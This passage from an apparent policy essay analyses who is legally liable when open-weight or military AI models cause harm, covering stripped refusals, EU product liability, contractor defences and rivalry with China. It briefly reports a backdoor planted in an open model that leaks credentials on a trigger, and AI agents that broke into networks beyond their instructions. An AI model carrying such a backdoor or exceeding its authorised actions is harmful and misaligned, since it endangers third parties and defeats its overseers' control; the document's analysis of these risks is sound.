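A developer could cite *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980) to argue that it is not responsible when somebody strips out a model's refusals. In that case, a New York employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a teenage worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for an alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, even if the alteration was foreseeable.

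But the same court took a different view in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), where a forklift's overhead guard was designed to be removable. Publishing weights with permission to alter them looks more like selling that forklift. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder, the court added that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. Such a warning protects a worker using the machine, but it does not protect the victims of someone who removes a model's safeguards in order to attack them.

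Other states are less generous to manufacturers. Indiana, for example, lets a manufacturer blame an alteration only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would count an alteration as "substantial" only if it changed the AI model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen and was the proximate cause of the harm. Removing a model's refusals would rarely qualify, because people do it so often. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it retrained the model to carry out malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. The test was sensible, but a developer that has run it can hardly claim it did not expect others to do the same.

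A developer has a much better defence if somebody else adds a kind of danger it had no reason to expect. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how researchers used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's models. Given a certain trigger, the altered model revealed a software project's login credentials. If a criminal circulated such a copy, Alibaba could answer that it had published a different file. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a digital signature on each model they download. These checks would also help a court work out whose version did the damage.

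Even if the alteration was foreseeable, the developer could argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that ends the developer's responsibility. Most American courts reject this argument when the crime was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness, though states differ. Meta could therefore be liable in Weil's example, in which terrorists use a modified Llama model.

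California's vetoed SB 1047 spelled out a developer's duty to take reasonable care, as another essay in Lawfare notes. The duty would have extended to altered copies of a model, unless someone had fine-tuned it with more than $10 million worth of computing power. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible.

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, but these do not settle who pays for the harm done by an altered copy of a model. Under the strict-liability bills in Rhode Island and New York, a criminal's victims would still have to prove that the developer was careless, because strict liability would not apply when the user was at fault. Illinois's failed SB 3444 was even more lenient, since a developer could have met its conditions for a liability shield and then published the weights.

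### Europe's exclusion for open-source software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products even if the manufacturers were careful. It covers software, including AI, but excludes free and open-source software supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". It applies to products that first reach the European market on or after 9 December 2026.

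Many open-weight developers may not qualify for the directive's open-source exemption. The directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that open source traditionally includes the materials needed to rebuild a system, so publishing weights alone may not be enough. Meta's Llama licence also restricts some commercial uses and forbids using the model to train competitors.

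To escape liability, the developer must also supply the model non-commercially. A non-profit research institute usually meets this condition, but a company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services might not, because a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. The company in the table, which publishes its model to earn $12 million, would probably be liable for defects.

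If the exclusion does apply, liability falls on any firm that builds the software into a commercial product. Suppose a university publishes a model and a German company uses it in a medical device that injures a patient. The patient can claim from the company under the directive, but not from the university, so the company has a reason to test the model first. This arrangement helps prevent accidents with products, but it does little about a criminal who downloads the model and uses it to attack a power station, because no company has put the model into a product.

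A commercial developer that falls outside the exclusion could still blame whoever altered its model. A firm that substantially modifies a product and markets it counts as a manufacturer. But unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a danger and the original manufacturer did not foresee the change in its risk assessment. The original manufacturer also remains responsible for modifications it authorises. A victim could argue that an open licence authorises every modification. The developer would reply that general permission to alter a model is not approval of each alteration. Courts have not yet settled the question.

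Under the directive, misuse by a third party does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if its product was defective. But victims would first have to show that criminals' ability to alter a model makes it defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can expect in reasonably foreseeable use, which may not include an elaborate crime. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury and damage to private property or data. An injured patient could claim, but a hospital could not recover the cost of ruined computers.

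Europe's Product Liability Directive expressly covers AI and excludes only non-commercial open-source software. Ball's claim in Hyperdimensional that Europe's software liability rules cover neither open-source software nor any AI system is therefore too broad. The European Commission did withdraw a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to AI Standard of Care, that proposal would have helped victims obtain evidence from developers and let courts presume causation in some cases. People whom the Product Liability Directive does not help can still sue under national law, but without those advantages.

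Each member state must also pass its own law to implement the directive. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline, its residents generally cannot use the directive itself to sue a private company, so for a while a developer's liability may depend on where its victims live.

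### How soon a free substitute arrives

Open-weight models could also help developers of closed models escape liability. A criminal whom a closed model turns away can download an open one, so the closed model's developer could avoid liability if courts accept the substitute-model defence. How often the defence could succeed depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the gap in general capability in May 2026. The table adds AISI's figures and other estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

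| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking ability | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |

The gap narrowed on AISI's tests but not on Epoch's general index, so it isn't clear that open models are catching up. But even if the gap stays at a few months, its length can decide whether a developer adds safeguards. Suppose criminals would do $5 million of harm with a new closed model, spread evenly over a year, and $3 million of safeguards would prevent it. Suppose also that courts accept the defence as soon as an open model is equally capable. If that takes ten months, the developer would owe about $4.2 million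 without safeguards, so it would add them. It wouldn't if the gap were seven months, because it would then owe about $2.9 million, which is less than the safeguards cost.

In a real case, the developer would need better evidence than an average. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. If a closed model had completed such an attack, its developer could hardly claim that GLM-5.2 would have done the same. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

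Price is unlikely to deter criminals, however. AISI estimates that a long run of its simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

A rival can eventually add safeguards to its closed model, but nobody can add them to every copy of an open one, so other developers can cite the open model as an excuse indefinitely. An open model can also help to justify the next release. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Comparing each new model only with those already available can lower standards in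 the same way as a promise to stay comparable to a rival.

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. In May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, compared with 140.8 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and 159.4 for OpenAI's best closed model. American victims would face the usual difficulties of suing foreign companies, although they could more easily sue an American company that built a product on one of the Chinese models.

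### The case for publishing weights

No developer seems to have said that it published weights to avoid liability, though one that did so would have little reason to admit it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They argued that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. In the letter (Microsoft, 2026), they also called for more competition and compared open weights to the open-source software on which generations of American entrepreneurs built companies.

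Outside scrutiny has some practical value. AISI notes that certain kinds of safety research require access to the weights. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, guardrails on closed models misclassified the company's efforts to investigate as an attack and blocked them, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks such benefits are overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He gives the example of a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

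Treasury Secretary Bessent opposes shielding developers from liability but wants more American open-source models to "push back against China" and keep a few large companies from controlling the rules, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. These aims could conflict, because strict liability would fall hardest on American companies that publish weights, while their Chinese competitors remained mostly out of reach.

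An economic argument also favors treating open-weight developers more leniently. They give away much of a model's value, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they might not publish even when publication would do more good than harm. In the example, publishing is better for society than running the model privately if the public gets more than $10 million of benefit that the company can't charge for. Under negligence, a court could weigh this benefit against the harm when deciding whether publication was reasonable, whereas strict liability disregards the benefit and a blanket exemption disregards the harm.

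In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball says the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweigh the risk they add, but this could change with future models. Public Knowledge (2024), an American campaign group, discussed a safe harbour for open models based on certification and testing. Those tests would have to cover what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards, because the developer can't recall a released model if the tests prove wrong.

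## Whether government contracts and national security remove liability

A developer that sells to the US government can also try to blame the government for the harm. Victims usually can't sue the government over a policy decision, even a bad one. American law extends some of this protection to companies that carry out such decisions, and it lets agencies promise to pay damages that a contractor owes.

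The leading American developers now work for the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes them as deals to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". In 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI also agreed to supply the military's classified networks.

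Anthropic insisted that its Pentagon contract ban domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a decision that a federal judge overturned in August. The military kept using Anthropic's models during the dispute (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Later in August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

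The military uses AI systems ranging from chatbots on office computers to systems that help choose targets. Whether a developer has a defence against liability depends mostly on what the government asked the developer to do.

### When the government chose the design

In the 1980s a Marine helicopter crashed during a training exercise, and the pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. But the government's contract required it to open outward. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court created what lawyers call the government contractor defence for such cases. It has three conditions:

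- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The government can't be sued for choosing a design, and the justices didn't want juries to second-guess that choice by holding the manufacturer liable. The defence therefore generally doesn't apply if the government bought a stock model, or if its specifications didn't mention the feature that caused the harm. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) repeats an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much cooling it wants. State law can still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature, because the manufacturer can obey both the contract and state law.

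A general chatbot on the Pentagon's portal looks like a stock model. A custom system may be closer to the air conditioner than to the helicopter, since a customer can easily specify what an AI model should achieve but not how it should work inside. Koesters and Lemons, lawyers who advise contractors, make this point in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* and think the other two conditions are also harder to meet for AI. Suppose a contract allows an agent one unauthorised action in every 10,000, and one such action shuts down a hospital. The developer would say that the agent met its specification, but the hospital would reply that nobody had specified an attack on a hospital.

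The developer also usually understands its model's failures better than the government does, so it has more to warn about. The Pentagon's contracts may help with this, because they require developers to provide "risk forecasting". A briefing about a particular danger could count as a warning, though a general talk about the future of AI probably wouldn't. The condition covers only dangers the developer knows of, so it gives the developer no reason to look for new ones.

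The defence can also reward a developer for getting a dangerous feature into the contract. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported finding a contract document calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, but withdrew this within hours. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. If the clause had been in force, OpenAI could have argued that the government chose a model that would obey requests a consumer model would refuse, though "minimal" may be too vague to count as a precise specification. If OpenAI's account is right, it kept its safeguards by rejecting the clause, but also gave up this possible defence.

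In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts within 180 days. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a comment on his strategy, argues that this moves responsibility for managing risk to the government. The language probably doesn't move much legal liability, because permission to use a model for any lawful purpose doesn't tell the developer how to build it. A draft clause for civilian agencies goes further and forbids AI systems to refuse work because of the contractor's own policies, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026). Under that clause, a state-law duty to refuse would contradict the contract, which is the kind of conflict *Boyle* requires.

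### When the contractor followed orders

Contractors that provide a service can use the defence from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). A company built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the river then washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The company was not liable to the family, because the government had the power to order the work and the company followed its instructions. A contractor loses this defence if it exceeds its instructions or if the government had no authority to give them. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court denied the defence to a marketing company accused of sending Navy recruitment texts to people who had not agreed to receive them, contrary to the Navy's instructions.

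Two decisions in 2026 made these defences less useful to contractors. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced by FindLaw), a company ran a detention centre for the immigration authorities. It made detainees clean the common areas without pay and could put those who refused in solitary confinement. The company said its contract authorised this, but the trial court found no such instruction. The company wanted to appeal before trial.

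In February all nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait to appeal. *Yearsley* lets a contractor argue that it acted lawfully, but doesn't exempt it from trial. A contractor with a good defence may therefore have to hand over documents and go through a trial before a higher court considers that defence. This makes lawsuits more expensive to fight and strengthens victims' position in settlement talks. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) predicts that the decision will change how contractors budget for risk.

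*Hencely* arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, and had made the bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job. The Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. A lower court nonetheless threw out an injured soldier's claim, on the theory that suits over combat activities under military command can't proceed in wartime. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in April by six votes to three. It held that Fluor could not claim the government's protection for conduct that the government had neither ordered nor authorised.

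This matters a lot for AI agents, which sometimes do things that nobody ordered. Suppose the Pentagon hires a developer to test the defences of a military network, and the developer's agent also breaks into a supplier's network. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face. The developer would struggle to show that the government had authorised the second break-in. Contractor defences therefore offer the least protection when an agent exceeds its instructions, which is among the kinds of accident that worry people most.

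Liability for combat uses is less clear. Tillipman cites a report that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside another contractor's system, proposed targets during the American campaign in Iran. If a commander approves a bad target, the military has made the decision to strike. *Hencely* does not rule out a separate claim that the developer trained its model carelessly. But the developer would probably blame the commander, and the three dissenting justices warned that this sort of defence would require courts to judge military decisions.

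### What Congress has already provided

Several statutes offer protection that doesn't depend on these court decisions. The SAFETY Act of 2002 covers technologies that defend against terrorism. If the Department of Homeland Security designates a product and a terrorist attack leads to a lawsuit over that product, the seller can't owe more in damages than the amount of insurance the department required it to carry. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the government contractor defence applies, even if the seller sold the product to a private customer. Victims can overcome this presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it gave information to the department.

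The act protects technology that people use against an attack, so an AI system that spots intruders at a power station might qualify, but a chatbot that helped a terrorist would not. The act also does not cover accidents unrelated to terrorism. Where it does apply, a low insurance requirement could weaken the seller's reason to take precautions, unless its insurer charged a lower premium to sellers who took them.

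Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the Pentagon and some other agencies indemnify a contractor, which means promising to pay its damages. The promise covers "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks beyond the contractor's insurance, and it can be unlimited. It covers ordinary carelessness, but not wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's senior managers. Unlike a legal defence that blocks a claim, an indemnity lets victims sue and collect damages, which are paid with taxpayers' money.

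It isn't clear whether any AI developer has such a promise. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's deals with the four companies, and its article mentions no indemnity. But the government had blacked out large parts of them and had not yet handed over the equivalent documents for most of the classified deals.

When the government uses the Defense Production Act to make a company accept or prioritise an order, section 707 protects the company from liability for harm that results from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. According to Tillipman, officials were reportedly ready to use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. If those powers included the Defense Production Act, Anthropic might have gained this defence for work it no longer wanted to do.

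However, section 707 may protect companies less than it seems to. The government bought Agent Orange, a herbicide it sprayed in Vietnam, partly through compulsory orders. Veterans sued the manufacturers, which settled for $180 million in 1984 and then asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 did not require the government to do so. The Court left open whether the section covers injuries or only complaints from customers whose orders the company had to delay.

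Secrecy can also defeat a valid claim. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of a trial if disclosure would endanger national security. A contractor can't invoke the privilege, but it may benefit when the government does. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims that a defective weapons system had failed to protect sailors on the USS *Stark* from Iraqi missiles, because a trial would have risked exposing military secrets. Someone harmed by a classified AI system might lose the same way, even if the developer was careless.

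Congress could add to this list. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) suggests that Congress could overrule *Hencely* or limit contractors' protection further, and notes that a statute already shields contractors that test atomic weapons.

### One model, three customers

Suppose developer A sells the public and Pentagon offices the same standard agent for defending computer networks. A also adapts the agent for the military, whose contract requires the agent to strike back at attackers without waiting for human approval. Finally, the government orders A to use the agent to disable a particular server. In all three cases, the agent shuts down a hospital's computers.

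| Version | What the hospital says went wrong | A's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The agent lacked an ordinary safeguard | None |
| Military | The agent should have asked a human first | *Boyle*, if A warned of the danger |
| Military | A trained the agent carelessly, so it mistook the hospital for the attacker | Probably none |
| Government order | The server named in the order was the hospital's | *Yearsley*, or perhaps section 707 |
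| Government order | The agent went on to disable a second server | Probably none |

A single contract can protect A against the hospital's claim about the missing human approval, which was the government's choice, but not against a claim about the training, which was A's. A's position is even weaker if the flaw was already in the standard version, since the government can hardly have chosen it. The parties may also dispute where the standard version ends and the adapted one begins. The National Law Review warns contractors that the government may claim ownership of an adapted model because it paid for the adaptation, even if the underlying model was entirely commercial.

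If the government had no legal power to order the attack on the server, *Yearsley* would not protect A. Section 707 still could if the order came under the Defense Production Act.

It seems fair that A shouldn't pay for the government's choices, but often nobody else pays either. If the Pentagon decides not to require human approval, even though requiring it would be worth the cost, A can raise the *Boyle* defence and the government is immune. The hospital bears the loss, and neither organisation that could have prevented it expects to pay damages. The Pentagon has other reasons to avoid shutting down American hospitals, but tort law doesn't give it an additional one.

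### The argument from rivalry with China

Some people would protect developers from liability even without a government contract, because of the rivalry with China. If Chinese AI became decisively better, the harm to the United States might be far greater than that of an accident. An American developer earns only a small part of the value of preventing this, yet full liability would make it pay for all the harm its models do. It might then hold back a model that the country needs. A jury would consider the plaintiff's injury but not the danger from abroad. Meanwhile, CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* notes that Chinese law requires companies to support the state's objectives.

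This argument is economically sound, but it supports paying developers more rather than excusing them from damages. Suppose a military model is worth $38 million to the country, and the developer would receive $8 million of that. As in the earlier example, $3 million of precautions would cut the expected harm from $15 million to $10 million. The table shows the developer's gain or loss, and the country's net benefit after subtracting precautions and harm.

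| | Developer takes precautions | Developer does not | What it does | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | –$5m | –$7m | Doesn't supply the model | $0 |
| Government pays all damages | $5m | $8m | Supplies it without precautions | $23m |
| Strict liability, with a price $6m higher | $1m | –$1m | Supplies it with precautions | $25m |

The government can get the model built by paying a higher price instead of indemnifying the developer, which would remove the developer's reason to make the model safe. The judges in *Boyle* worried that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits to the government, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that *Hencely* will affect what contractors charge. But if several developers compete for a contract, a careful one can still bid less because it expects to pay less for lawsuits.

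An indemnity makes more sense for a disaster too large for the developer or its insurer to pay for, because it would at least compensate the victims. The government could preserve some of the developer's incentive to be careful by making it pay the first part of any loss, as the Price-Anderson Act does through reactor owners' insurance. The government could also require particular precautions and inspect them, and it would have good reason to, since it would be paying for accidents.

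Another weakness of a general shield as a response to China is that it would also protect American developers who cut corners to beat one another. Carelessly developed AI can also harm national security directly. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. That was a minor nuisance, but a similar mistake on a military network might do more harm.

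The Trump administration agrees that beating China is vital, but in 2026 it rejected both new restrictions on AI and an exemption from liability. Pringle reports in Fortune that the president wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Treasury Secretary Bessent refused developers a liability shield. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules.

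In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which told developers to disclose incidents and "remedy any and all harm". Its head, Jay Clayton, said of AI that hacks government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

These statements don't change the law on contractors. A developer could still cite *Boyle* if the government had specified the feature that caused the damage, and an agency could still agree to indemnify a developer under the 1958 law without asking Congress for a general liability shield. Clayton's rule would be harder to apply to a model that the government had adapted for its own use. His task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI.
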